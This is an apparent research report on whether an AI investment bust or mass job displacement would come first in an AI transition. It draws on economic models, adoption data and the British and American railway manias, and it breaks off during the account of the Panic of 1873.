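# Job Losses or Financial Correction First? Forecasting the Order of Events in an AI Transition

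## What would it mean for job losses or a crash to come first?

An AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence spreads through an economy far enough to change what firms produce and whom they employ. It could bring two shocks. Programs may take over work faster than people can find other jobs, and investors who have put enormous sums into AI companies and their data centres may decide that they paid too much and sell. Either shock could happen without the other. AI shares fell steeply in the autumn of 2026, while *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that US unemployment slipped to 4.0% that November. Whether the crash came first depends on how far shares must fall to count as a crash, and how many people must lose work for the job losses to count.

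### How automation removes work and new work appears

A job is a bundle of tasks. When a machine or program can do one of them more cheaply than a worker, the employer automates it, and the job shrinks, changes or disappears. Economists call this the displacement effect. There is also an opposing reinstatement effect, in which new tasks appear that people do better than machines, and firms, many of them new, hire people to do them.

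Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, put both effects into one framework. What workers earn in an industry equals its value added (sales minus bought-in inputs) multiplied by the share of it that goes to labour:

wage bill = value added × labour share

Automation lowers the labour share, but it also makes production cheaper, which tends to raise value added, so total wages can rise or fall. Suppose an industry adds $100 million of value and pays out 60% in wages. If automation cuts the share to 50%, value added has to reach $120 million for total wages to return to $60 million. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, new tasks push the labour share back up and always raise the demand for labour. They attribute three decades of slow employment growth in American industries to faster displacement of workers, especially in manufacturing, a weaker boost to labour demand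 from new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, illustrates the mechanism with an imagined supermarket that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to supervise them. Output per worker rises and employment falls. To keep all four people busy at that ratio, the shop would need sixteen kiosks and four times the customers, and demand for groceries is unlikely to grow that much. The outcome may be much better where demand can grow or where the technology creates other kinds of work. For example, 60% of American jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. But that change took place over 78 years, so it is weak evidence about what will happen to a displaced cashier in the next two.

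Displacement can start without layoffs if firms stop hiring junior workers. Tawil cites a Stanford preprint of November 2025 which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations (those whose tasks AI systems can do or speed up) had fallen 16% relative to other groups, while employment among older workers held steady. Early displacement is this kind of relative fall in exposed groups while total employment does not fall.

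### Jobs that depend on the building

People can also lose work because of AI without being replaced by a program, since some jobs depend on wiring data centres and making the equipment inside them. Rainey reports that in November 2026, when total US payrolls shrank by 6,000, manufacturing added 13,000 jobs with the help of AI investment, and construction added 8,000. Employ America's *Labor Market Recap January 2026* (2026), a research group's reading of the monthly figures, reports that construction gains were concentrated among specialty contractors on non-residential sites, a category that includes electricians and plumbers.

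These jobs last as long as the spending does. Donovan (2026), chief economist of UBS Global Wealth Management, argues in *Anatomy of an AI reckoning* that growth in a bubble depends on continually building infrastructure, because the finished infrastructure earns less than its backers promised. If the building stops, electricians' contracts end. This is investment-linked job loss, and it would happen even if AI could not do any paid task.

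Job losses caused by automation are hard to distinguish in practice from those caused by a financial correction. In principle, automation lets a firm keep up its output with fewer people, whereas a halt in construction reduces both output and employment. But a programmer who loses a job when an AI start-up runs out of money works in an occupation highly exposed to AI, even though the cause is a funding decision. Employers' explanations do not settle the matter either. Donovan expects that after a bust, corporate leaders will have to find "alternative excuses for cyclical staff layoffs", which implies that some layoffs now attributed to AI have ordinary causes.

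### From a fall in shares to a financial crisis

By the usual convention, given in Charles Schwab's *Market Correction*, a correction is a fall of more than 10% from the peak and a bear market is a fall of 20% or more. Most corrections do not become bear markets; only six did in Schwab's list of past declines in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Crossing either threshold does not itself change the wider economy, but it may affect trading. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nasdaq 100 sits just half a point from official bear market territory* (2026) reported that the technology-heavy index was 19.5% below its peak on 25 November and that a confirmed bear market can trigger rules-based selling.

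The economists Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You used a much higher threshold in their study of bubbles. According to Charles Schwab's *What Is a Market Bubble?*, they defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% within two years of a large price rise.

Even a fall of that size need not bring a recession. Morningstar's *What's the Difference Between a Bear Market and a Correction?* explains that a bear market is defined by falling prices, while a recession is defined by falling output, by a common rule of thumb two consecutive quarters of shrinking GDP. A bear market can cause a recession only if the losses reduce spending. Shareholders may feel poorer and buy less, and companies that depended on cheap capital may close or stop building. Donovan expects the effect on consumption to be limited, because relatively few households own most of the shares and the boom has centred on a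 small number of companies, the largest of which have other businesses. S&P Global's *Picture This* (2025) reports a harsher scenario in which the United States still avoids a recession, even though the S&P 500 loses more than half its value, overindebted technology firms default and more than 2.5 million Americans lose their jobs.

Both scenarios depend on their assumptions, and Donovan's is the more vulnerable because it assumes the boom is narrow. The boom does involve few companies, but they have a large effect on the stock market. NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) cites a J.P. Morgan analysis which found that 42 AI-related companies had accounted for about two-thirds of the S&P 500's price gains since early 2024. Anyone whose pension includes an ordinary index fund is therefore invested in the boom. AI construction also adds directly to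 economic output. Oliver Wyman's *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?* quotes an estimate by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that AI-driven infrastructure investment supplied 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025.

A bust becomes a financial crisis mostly because of debt. Oliver Wyman, a consultancy, separates a collapse in share valuations alone from a "hybrid" case in which borrowing amplifies the fall. When shares drop, the loss stops with their owners. When a borrower cannot repay, the lender also takes a loss and may then refuse credit to businesses unconnected to AI. NPR, drawing on the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, describes a recurring pattern in manias in which prices fall but the debts remain. Borrowing played a smaller part in the dot-com boom, and a relatively mild recession followed. AI-related companies are now borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars.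 Donovan, though calm about consumption, singles out small banks that lend to AI companies or hold their deposits, where rumours on social media could start a run.

### Working thresholds

The table lists the thresholds that separate these events. The thresholds for an AI investment bust and mass displacement are this report's own; no exchange or statistical agency publishes them.

| Event | Threshold |
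|---|---|
| Financial correction | Share prices at least 10% below their peak (at 20%, a bear market) |
| AI investment bust | AI-exposed shares at least 40% below their peak, and yearly spending on AI infrastructure shrinking |
| Financial crisis | Lenders fail or need rescue, and credit dries up for borrowers who had no part in the boom |
| Early displacement | Employment falls in AI-exposed groups relative to others, while total employment holds up |
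| Mass displacement | The employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 falls at least 2 percentage points from its peak, mostly in AI-exposed jobs |

The bust has two conditions because a fall in share prices does not by itself change what gets built. Companies could lose 40% of their market value and keep building, in which case the electricians would keep their contracts.

The unemployment rate can miss job losses because it leaves out people who have given up looking for work. Rainey attributes November's drop in unemployment to workers leaving the labour force, and reports that the labour force shrank by 1 million over the past year. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, disputes the yearly figure because the statisticians adopted new population estimates in January 2026 without revising earlier months. In an experimental series that does revise them, the labour force grew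 by 337,000. The share of 25- to 54-year-olds in work is largely unaffected by this dispute, and it leaves out most students and retirees. Berger puts it at 80.7% in November 2026, compared with the cycle high of 80.9% that Employ America reported in January. A fall to 78.9% or lower would count as mass displacement.

The clause about AI-exposed jobs matters because a recession alone can lower the employment rate for people aged 25 to 54 by 2 points or more. The monthly table in the Economic Policy Institute's *What to Watch on Jobs Day* goes back to 1989, and the rate has fallen that far four times since then, after the peaks of 1990, 2000, 2007 and 2020. Recessions explain all four declines well enough without AI. In S&P Global's scenario, 2.5 million jobs are lost. About 130 million Americans are between 25 and 54, so the rate would drop by about 1.3 points if two-thirds of those jobs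 were theirs, and by 1.9 if all of them were. A bust could therefore bring the country close to the threshold with hardly any automation.

Displacement could do serious harm without reaching the threshold, because the measure misses some of it. Most of the young workers in the Stanford preprint are under 25, so the measure excludes them. It also doesn't count the harm to people who lose a well-paid office job and take a worse one, since they are still employed.

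The dot-com years show how much the order can depend on the threshold chosen, leaving aside why people lost their jobs. The S&P 500 peaked in March 2000, was down 20% by March 2001, and was down 40% only in July 2002. The employment rate in the Economic Policy Institute's table peaked at 81.9% in April 2000 and was 2 points lower by October 2001. If a crash means a 20% fall in the S&P 500, it came seven months before that 2-point drop in employment, but if it means a 40% fall, it came nine months after. The Nasdaq Composite, which had more technology companies, was down 40% by November 2000, so by that index the crash came first even with the 40% threshold. This is a reason to tie the bust threshold to AI-exposed shares rather than the market as a whole.

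### The possible orders

Call the date of an AI investment bust *B*, the date at which mass displacement crosses its threshold *M*, and the end of the period under study *H*. The possibilities are these:

- Correction-first: the bust precedes mass displacement and both happen in time (*B* < *M* ≤ *H*).
- Displacement-first: mass displacement precedes the bust and both happen in time (*M* < *B* ≤ *H*).
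- Only one of the two happens by *H*. This can be a bust without mass displacement, or the reverse.
- Neither happens by *H*.

"Correction-first" is shorthand for a full bust coming first; a 10% correction would not be enough. "Neither" could still include a bear market and a few bad years for graduates.

The horizon matters as much as the thresholds. If a bust came in 2028 and mass displacement in 2033, an observer who stopped counting in 2030 would record only a bust, while one who stopped in 2035 would record that the bust came first. A forecast that one event will come first is incomplete without either a date by which both should have happened or an estimate of how likely it is that one never will.

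Both could also arrive in a single recession. In what NPR calls the "AI double whammy," a bust starts a downturn, and firms that need to cut costs use the downturn to replace staff with AI. The crash and the job losses might then come only a few months apart, and knowing which came first would reveal little about what people went through. The order would also be hard to establish. Share prices are available every day and employment rates every month, but it may not be clear whether AI or the slump caused a job loss until output recovers and employers either rehire or do not.

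### Why the order might matter

Job losses and a crash can each hasten or delay the other. A crash can speed up displacement by putting firms under pressure to save on wages, or slow it by leaving them without money for new systems. Displacement can bring on a crash if people without wages stop spending and repaying loans. It can also postpone one, because employers who replace staff with AI provide the revenue needed to justify AI share prices. Mass displacement would suggest there was no bubble in Donovan's sense, which is that investments fail to deliver what their backers promised, but a technology can work and still lose money for those who financed it. NPR cites the analyst Benedict Evans, who warns that competition between similar AI models could push prices down until little profit is left. Lower prices would hurt investors and make replacing workers cheaper, so both shocks could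 have the same cause.

The order affects how much money a household has left when the second event happens. A family that loses a wage after a crash has halved its retirement account has less to live on than one that loses a wage at the top of the market and can sell shares at a good price. Many families own no shares, so a crash affects them mainly through their employers. A government that has already borrowed to pay for a financial rescue may also have less room to support displaced workers afterwards.

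Voters will also look for someone to blame, perhaps financiers after a crash or AI companies after a wave of layoffs, but the target is hard to predict. Investors and their bankers created the railway bubble that collapsed in the Panic of 1873, yet NPR recounts that the turmoil afterwards fed both a populist uprising and the first major crackdown on immigration in American history.

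## Why do share prices move before a technology changes jobs?

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price can change within minutes when investors revise their expectations, even about profits many years away. Jobs respond more slowly because an employer first has to buy the new technology, fit it into the work and discover that the same output now takes fewer people. If that takes decades, investors can become too optimistic and then lose confidence before many workers notice any change. This is the theoretical case for correction-first, and it depends mostly on how long adoption takes.

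### What a delay does to a share price

Standard finance theory values a company by adding up the cash it will generate in every future year. It discounts each year's amount, because investors have to wait for the money and may never get it. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a review of whether AI is in a bubble, start from a version of this formula:

value today = sum over all future years *t* of cash flow in year *t* ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ

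Here *r* is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors demand. Suppose a company will earn nothing for nine years and $10 billion a year from the tenth year on. At a discount rate of 8%, it is worth about $63 billion now. If investors learn that customers will need five more years to adopt the product, its value falls by nearly a third, to about $43 billion, on the day of the news. No one has yet lost a job to the product, and the people it was going to replace will keep their jobs five years longer. The same news can therefore cause a correction and postpone job losses.

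Good news raises share prices as quickly as bad news lowers them, so the speed of markets does not by itself mean that a crash will come first. Shares could rise early and stay high if the expected profits arrive. For a correction to come first, there must be a disappointment or a rise in the discount rate before the job losses. A longer wait leaves more time for either. If the risk of a crash were 5% every year, the chance of at least one would be 23% over five years and 87% over 40. Waiting also costs money. Wang and Chen quote a Goldman Sachs model that puts AI-related capital spending at about $765 billion in 2026, and they find that in some parts of the industry spending has grown faster than the revenue it is supposed to bring in.

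### How long adoption has taken

The best-known case is electricity, because of "The Dynamo and the Computer", a 1990 article by the Stanford economic historian Paul David. To explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity, David argued that electric power had been just as slow to raise it. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter essay on David's work, the light bulb dates from 1879, but by the turn of the century only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories.

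*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over that decade, manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used grew by more than 5% a year, up from less than 1% a year over the previous three decades or so.

Part of the delay came from the price of power, which fell substantially in real terms only after 1914–17. But David and Wright attribute most of it to the factories themselves. A steam-powered plant had one large engine that turned shafts and belts throughout the building. Owners who bought electric motors at first used them to turn sections of the same shafts, which saved little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Machines could then stand on a single floor in the order the work required, and a fault in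 one department no longer stopped the rest. That usually meant a new building, and it did not pay to scrap an old one that still worked. Labour costs mattered too. After mass immigration from Europe ended, real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, while factories were being rebuilt.

Electricity could be an unusually slow case, but the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. They inferred the date of adoption from the shape of each country's usage curve. Use tends to climb steeply soon after a technology arrives and then flatten, so a curve that is still steep implies a late arrival. In a 2008 draft, the average is 47 years and the median is 35. Steamships, motor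 ships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while PCs and the internet took less than 15 years. For every ten years later a technology was invented, the lag between invention and adoption was 4.3 years shorter on average.

Later data continue the trend. In a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 14 years for PCs, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

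These figures overstate the acceleration if they are used to forecast job losses. 4G launched in 2009 and the data end in 2023, so no country could have recorded a lag much above 14 years. The 4G measure also counts people within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. More important, the lag covers only the time until a technology arrives in a country, while displacement depends on how widely employers use it after that. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that Comin and a co-author, Martí Mestieri, found that the time to first arrival has shrunk while the time to wide use within a country may have grown.

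### The productivity J-curve

Firms' accounts and official statistics make a new technology look worse than it is while firms are adopting it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A technology like AI needs investment that is hard to measure, such as reorganising work, retraining staff and cleaning up data. Statisticians count the labour that goes into this investment but leave out most of what it produces.

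Suppose a firm has 100 employees and sales of $10 million a year, or $100,000 per employee. It buys an AI system and assigns ten people to sort out its records, rewrite its procedures and train their colleagues. The other 90 bring in $9 million, so measured productivity drops to $90,000. The ten have produced something valuable, but the firm does not sell it, so it is not counted as output. Two years later all 100 are back at their ordinary work, sales reach $12 million and measured productivity is $120,000. This exaggerates the gain, because part of the extra $2 million is the return on an investment that nobody recorded. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, like a J.

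The firm kept all 100 people during the dip because the reorganisation needed them. It could not choose between selling more and producing the same $10 million with 84 people until the dip ended. By then, its shareholders had seen two years of costs and no gains. If enough firms are in the dip at once, investors may give up on the technology shortly before it starts to work.

An investor who understands the J-curve would value the hidden investment and keep the shares. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson use stock-market values to estimate how large that investment is, which works if share prices are roughly right. In a bubble, their estimates would include hidden capital that does not exist, so an observer cannot tell from high AI share prices whether firms are in the dip of the J-curve or have wasted the money.

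### Falling prices for a technology that works

The finance economists Lubos Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argue in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) that share prices can rise and then fall even when investors act rationally. In their model, nobody knows at first how productive a new technology will be, and investors learn by watching it operate on a small scale. At that stage the risk is idiosyncratic, meaning that it affects a few companies and investors can offset it by owning shares in many others. Good results raise expected profits, which pushes share prices up. But good results also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. As that becomes more likely, the risk becomes systematic, meaning that it affects everybody and no mix of shares can offset it. Investors then demand a higher return, and this higher discount rate lowers share prices.

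In a hypothetical example, a share expected to pay $4 a year forever is priced at $80 when the discount rate is 5%. Good results raise the expected payment to $6 and the price to $120. As wide adoption becomes likely, the discount rate rises to 8% and the price falls to $75, even though the expected payment is still $6.

In a 2007 draft, Pástor and Veronesi say that this rise and fall in share prices occurs with technologies that firms eventually adopt, so it is visible only in hindsight. While prices are rising, nobody can be sure that adoption will follow, and an investor who bets on a fall cannot expect to profit. They find support for their model in the prices of American railway shares from 1830 to 1861 and internet shares from 1992 to 2005. They expect the largest swings when uncertainty is high and adoption is fast, and both are true of AI.

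In Pástor and Veronesi's model, share prices fall shortly before large-scale adoption, and so before most displacement. This makes it the neatest theoretical argument that a financial correction would precede job losses. But Gutierrez and Ready (2026) re-examined the model in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* and found that, with its original numbers, a bubble appears only in an illustrative version that fixes the date of the adoption decision in advance. Bubbles are not a natural result when firms can choose when to adopt, as they can with AI. Gutierrez and Ready also found no sign of the model's distinctive price pattern in the dot-com boom, one of the two episodes in which Pástor and Veronesi had found support.

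Even if the model is right, applying it to AI raises a further difficulty. A price fall of this kind means firms are about to adopt the technology on a large scale, so it gives them no reason to stop building what the technology needs. There could therefore be a deep bear market without the fall in infrastructure spending that an AI investment bust requires.

### Perez's sequence

The economist Carlota Perez gave the best-known historical version of the correction-first view in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She argues that a technological revolution begins with an installation period, when financiers pour money into the new industries until investment becomes a frenzy and a crash follows. At the turning point after the crash, governments and firms adjust their institutions. The technology then spreads through the rest of the economy and brings broad growth, in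 what she calls the deployment period. Wang and Chen use her framework to argue that a technology can be transformative and still attract too much capital while it is being installed.

Perez counts five technological revolutions, which began with mechanised cotton spinning in 1771, steam railways in 1829, cheap steel and electricity in 1875, the mass-produced car in 1908 and the microprocessor in 1971. By her account, each of the four that had finished when she wrote had its crash in the middle. This would be modest evidence even if she had predicted the sequence beforehand, because a fair coin lands heads four times in a row once in sixteen tries, but she worked it out from those same cases.

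Perez's dating is also loose. Her turning point lasts about two years in the late 1840s and as long as fourteen in the United States after 1929. Her dates fit electricity least well. She places its crash in the 1890s and its deployment period in the years up to the First World War. Yet American factories got less than 5% of their power from electric motors in 1900, and David and Wright find that the productivity gains came in the 1920s. For Perez, the 1920s were the speculative phase of the next revolution, based on the car and the assembly line, but David and Wright treat the assembly line as part of electrification. If they are right, the gains from electricity came before the crash of 1929.

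The same freedom makes it hard to apply Perez's scheme to AI. If AI belongs to the computer revolution that began in 1971, then the dot-com crash was the turning point and her sequence gives no reason to expect another. If AI is a sixth revolution, the crash is still to come or has just begun. Even if crashes always came before wide use, mass displacement would not necessarily follow, because Perez describes deployment periods as times of growth in which people find work in the new industries.

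### Why the speed of adoption matters for jobs

If firms adopt AI slowly, job displacement may be both late and mild. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, November 2026) demonstrates this most clearly. Both researchers work at micro1, which recruits experts to help train AI models. In their model economy, firms give a task to AI when computing and human checking together cost less than a person's wage. Entrepreneurs can also use AI to develop new products, which eventually need staff. Esposito and Zhang then made computing in the model permanently 50% more efficient and cut the effort of starting a new project by a quarter.

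When the whole gain arrives at once, paid hours fall by 4.6% immediately and take about three years to recover. When it spreads over seven years, roughly the pace at which Esposito and Zhang think AI is being adopted, hours fall by at most 0.23%, in the fourth year, and recover before the end of the seventh. In both cases, hours are 0.3% above their starting level after 15 years.

Paid hours in existing production are the hours needed per unit multiplied by the number of units sold. AI reduces the hours per unit as soon as a firm starts using it. Selling more takes longer, because the firm has to find customers and expand distribution. If AI cuts the hours per unit by 5%, the firm must sell about 5.3% more to keep everyone busy. It cannot do that immediately, so people lose hours. If the same saving arrives over seven years, sales need to grow by only about three-quarters of a percent a year,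 and new products have time to start creating jobs.

Esposito and Zhang varied how quickly existing products can expand. The figures below are the largest percentage falls in paid hours compared with an economy without the AI improvement.

| Time over which the gain spreads | Sales of existing products never adjust | Sales close about a fifth of the gap each year | Sales adjust at once |
|---|---|---|---|
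| Sudden | 4.46 | 4.58 | 0.07 |
| 2 years | 1.91 | 1.09 | 0.05 |
| 5 years | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 7 years | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| 10 years | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Speed makes hardly any difference in the last column. It matters only because sales are slow to catch up.

The threshold for mass displacement is a fall of 2 percentage points in the employment rate of people aged 25 to 54. As a rough conversion, if all the lost hours were lost jobs and this age group bore its proportional share, the sudden case would lower the rate from 80.9% to about 77.2%, well past the threshold. Adoption over two years would lower it by at most 1.5 points, and adoption over seven years by about 0.2 points in the middle column. For a gain of this size, only near-instant adoption would cause mass displacement.

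The size of the gain is an assumption, though, and AI will improve more than once. A series of such gains, each arriving before sales had caught up with the last, could cause a much deeper fall. The model also assumes that wages adjust freely. In the sudden case, real wages drop by 9% at once, which makes human workers cheaper, so firms leave some tasks to them. If wages were slow to fall, as they usually are, firms would automate more and cut more hours. For both reasons, the model probably understates the harm to workers.

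Esposito and Zhang compared the model with American job flows in 72 industries up to early 2026. Industries more exposed to language models had not lost noticeably more jobs than others, which rules out a sudden shock of the size they simulated. This does not confirm slow adoption, because, as they acknowledge, payroll data would look the same at this stage if the technology had no effect. They also warn that official figures may exaggerate job losses for years, since freelancers and founders do new kinds of work before they appear on a payroll. If statisticians record that work one to three years late, a real dip of 0.23% looks like one of 0.6% to 1%.

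### Will AI be adopted faster?

One objection to this historical comparison is that AI needs no new factories. Most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection, and they can use a chatbot by typing to it. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites a Gallup survey in which 40% of American employees reported using AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier. In a separate tracker that Esposito and Zhang use, which covers only generative AI, the share of employed adults using it for their job rose from 33% in mid-2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026.

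How quickly AI reached 45% depends on the starting date. Esposito and Zhang count from the release of GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019. By that count AI took about seven years, close to the internet's pace and much faster than the PC's sixteen years. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 cuts AI's time to about three and a half years. The PC's time also shortens, but only to twelve years, if the count starts with the IBM PC of 1981.

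Firms are well behind their workers in adopting AI. In the Census Bureau's regular survey, 3.7% of American businesses with employees were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10% were in October 2025. On a broader question about AI use in any business function, introduced the next month, the share was 17% at first and 24% by October 2026. If that pace held, half of firms would be using AI in at least one function by early 2030. The survey counts a firm that drafts its newsletters with a chatbot the same way as one that has automated its call centre. The share of firms that have reorganised work around AI, which is what matters for displacement, must therefore be lower.

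Some firms have gone much further and connected Anthropic's Claude models directly to their own software. Appel and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that 77% of this use was automation, meaning that the model completed a task rather than working through it with a person. The figure was about 50% among people using the ordinary Claude chat service. These firms are early adopters and unlikely to be typical, but they show what wider adoption may look like. Even they have to organise their information so that a model can use it. This work is comparable to rebuilding a factory for a new technology, and Appel and colleagues suspect that for some firms it will involve costly changes to data and organisation.

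AI could do some of the rebuilding itself. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the observation that skilled workers used to figure out how to put a new technology to use, and that AI might now take over that role. If it does, electricity and PCs are a poor guide, because their adoption was limited by human effort that nobody could automate. In Esposito and Zhang's model, shortening adoption from seven years to two makes the dip in hours almost five times as deep and leaves much less time for investors to lose patience first.

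Faster adoption would not protect investors from a crash. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models a network of related technologies in which growth in one creates room for growth in the others, and adds a cycle of supply, demand and investment. The model produces chaotic booms and busts when either investment or the spread of innovation is too high. Roman and Bertolotti matched it to trading in non-fungible tokens, the digital collectibles that boomed in 2021, so it is weak evidence about data centres. But it illustrates how the rapid spread of a technology can lead an industry to expand beyond what its customers want. If that happened with AI, the crash and the job losses would arrive close together.

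## In what order did the railway manias play out?

In Britain in the 1840s and the United States in the 1870s, investors lost money before the people building the railways lost their jobs. The order is less clear for the workers whom railways replaced. British stage-coaches had been losing business for years before railway shares crashed, but this never came close to causing mass displacement.

### The British boom, 1843 to 1850

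A British railway company needed Parliament's permission before it could force landowners to sell. According to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), a long study of the Railway Mania by a University of Minnesota mathematician, Parliament authorised only 91 miles of new line in 1843, during a depression. A good harvest, falling interest rates and better dividends from existing lines then revived investors' interest. Parliament authorised 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. An index of railway share prices peaked at 167.9 in July 1845 and fell 64%, to 60.5, by October 1849.

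Investors could join the boom with little cash. Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, explains that a company might sell a £20 share for a £1 deposit and demand the rest in instalments, known as calls, as construction went on. If the share's price rose by £1, the buyer had doubled their money but still owed £19.

The table, from Odlyzko's figures, shows what happened to construction and to the railways' income while share prices rose and fell.

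| Year | Railway investment (£ million) | Miles open | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 4.8 | 2,044 | 2,202 |
| 1844 | 5.0 | 2,148 | 2,328 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2,441 | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 3,036 | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 3,945 | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5,345 | 1,833 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 6,032 | 1,890 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 6,621 | 1,918 |

British railway investment more than tripled in the two years after 1845, even though share prices were falling. Construction usually began about a year after Parliament approved a project, and shareholders had promised to pay further instalments on their shares when companies asked for them. By the time shareholders lost hope, they had spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it. Even so, companies had built only about half of the newly authorised mileage by the early 1850s. As this report defines an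 AI investment bust, spending must shrink as well as share prices fall, so by the same definition the British bust began no earlier than 1848.

In the autumn of 1847, Britain's financial system came close to collapse, and many people partly blamed railway companies, whose demand for money had pushed up interest rates. The government ended the panic by telling the Bank of England to exceed the legal limits on its lending. Odlyzko finds that the crisis had little effect on railway investors' spending, and that most of them still expected large profits until companies cut their dividends in 1849.

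### Why the shares fell

Many people at the time blamed the calls, which could force shareholders to sell some shares to pay for others. According to the research website Railway Mania, instalments also magnified the boom, and many investors could not keep up with them. But Odlyzko points out that prices stayed low after the calls had ended, so he puts most of the blame on poor profits. Construction cost about 50% more than planned, running costs took about half of revenue instead of the expected 40%, and revenue was 30% to 40% below forecast.

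In Pástor and Veronesi's model, by contrast, share prices fall because a technology is about to succeed and its risks spread to the whole economy. *'The Greatest Bubble in History'* (Campbell and Turner, 2010) tested this explanation with a daily index of British railway shares from 1843 to 1850 and found little evidence for it. The railways did succeed with the public, but shareholders lost money because they had paid prices that assumed more traffic than the railways got.

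### The builders

In May 1847, 22 months after shares peaked, a parliamentary return recorded 256,509 people building railways and 47,218 working on lines already open. Odlyzko puts the number of builders at about twice the size of the British army. An investor who sold at the first sign of trouble in 1845 would have been out of the market for almost two years while companies were still hiring.

Demand for the labourers who dug the lines then fell in the late 1840s, a drop that Brooke (1989) calls "catastrophic" in *The Railway Navvy*. Its size is uncertain. Banbury Museum reports that the 1851 census recorded nearly 40,000 railway construction workers, but the census counted people differently from the 1847 return. If employment fell in line with investment, about 77,000 workers would have been left in 1850 and 58,000 in 1851. On either estimate, around 200,000 jobs disappeared between 1847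 and 1851.

The history blog richardjohnbr (2008) puts 60,000 railway builders at about 1% of working men, so 200,000 would be more than 3%. Losing that share of the workforce's jobs is on the scale of mass displacement, but this job loss was linked to investment, and no machine had replaced these men.

The bust's effect on the wider economy is less clear. The economist Paul Krugman writes that plunging capital spending after the mania pushed Britain into a nasty recession. Odlyzko's figures support this for 1848, which is listed as a depression year, but they show a revival in 1849 and prosperity in 1850, even though railway investment nearly halved in 1850. Many of the navvies who lost work late in the slump were therefore looking for jobs in a recovering economy. Brooke finds that most were local farm workers, who probably went back to the fields, usually for lower pay. In southern Gloucestershire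 in the early 1840s, railway labourers earned 11p to 14p a day in modern decimal money, while farm labourers earned 9p.

Some navvies had already faced competition from machines. Brooke believes that most had been farm labourers or had worked in trades such as handloom weaving, which was losing out to power looms. The boom gave them better-paid work for a few years and may have hidden some of the job losses that textile machinery was causing. When it ended, the former weavers faced that competition again.

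### The trades that railways replaced

Railways most obviously hurt the coaching trade, which began to decline before the boom. Stage-coaches ran 48 million miles in 1836, 37 million in 1844 and 30 million in 1849, according to figures that Odlyzko takes from a Victorian history of the railways. More than half of that fall happened before railway shares peaked, because lines funded in an earlier mania, in the 1830s, were already running. British History Online cites an 1843 directory showing that York's coach services were already much reduced and some had disappeared.

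These figures count miles, so they do not show how many drivers, stable hands or innkeepers lost work. But the damage was limited. Coach owners moved many of their vehicles to shorter routes that took passengers to the stations, and the number of horses used in transport did not fall. Great Britain had 1.27 million horses in 1867 and 1.57 million in 1905. Railways also created new traffic. Passenger numbers rose from 24.7 million in 1842 to 72.9 million in 1850, according to UMass Dartmouth's *Construction of the rail network in Britain, 1830-1900* (2018).

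Canals came under serious pressure later than coaches, because the early railways earned most of their money from passengers. Freight revenue did not exceed passenger revenue until 1852, after the bust. Railways carried 5 to 6 million tons of freight in 1842, 38 million in 1850 and 88 million in 1860. Some of this freight would otherwise have gone by canal and some would not have moved at all, so the tonnage shows when competition grew but not how much the boatmen lost.

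Britain in the 1840s is a poor example of the correction-first order as defined for AI. Railways began displacing coach workers early but never in large numbers, and they caused no mass displacement after the bust. The closest match among the possible orders is a bust without mass displacement.

### The Panic of 1873

The American boom was similar but relied on riskier funding. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, writes that the railroad network doubled from 35,000 miles in 1865 to 70,000 in 1872. Construction spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, or nearly 5% of GDP. Stock markets were small, so companies raised more than three-quarters of the money by selling bonds. This was riskier because railroads had to keep finding people willing to lend, whereas British shareholders had already promised to pay the next call.

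Jay Cooke, the country's most prominent banker, had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a second railroad to the west coast. The Franco-Prussian War had unsettled European lenders, who had been major buyers of American railroad bonds. By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of the 350 American railroad companies were paying dividends. Cooke had raised only $14 million by the start of 1873 and began lending the railroad his depositors' money, which they could withdraw at any time.

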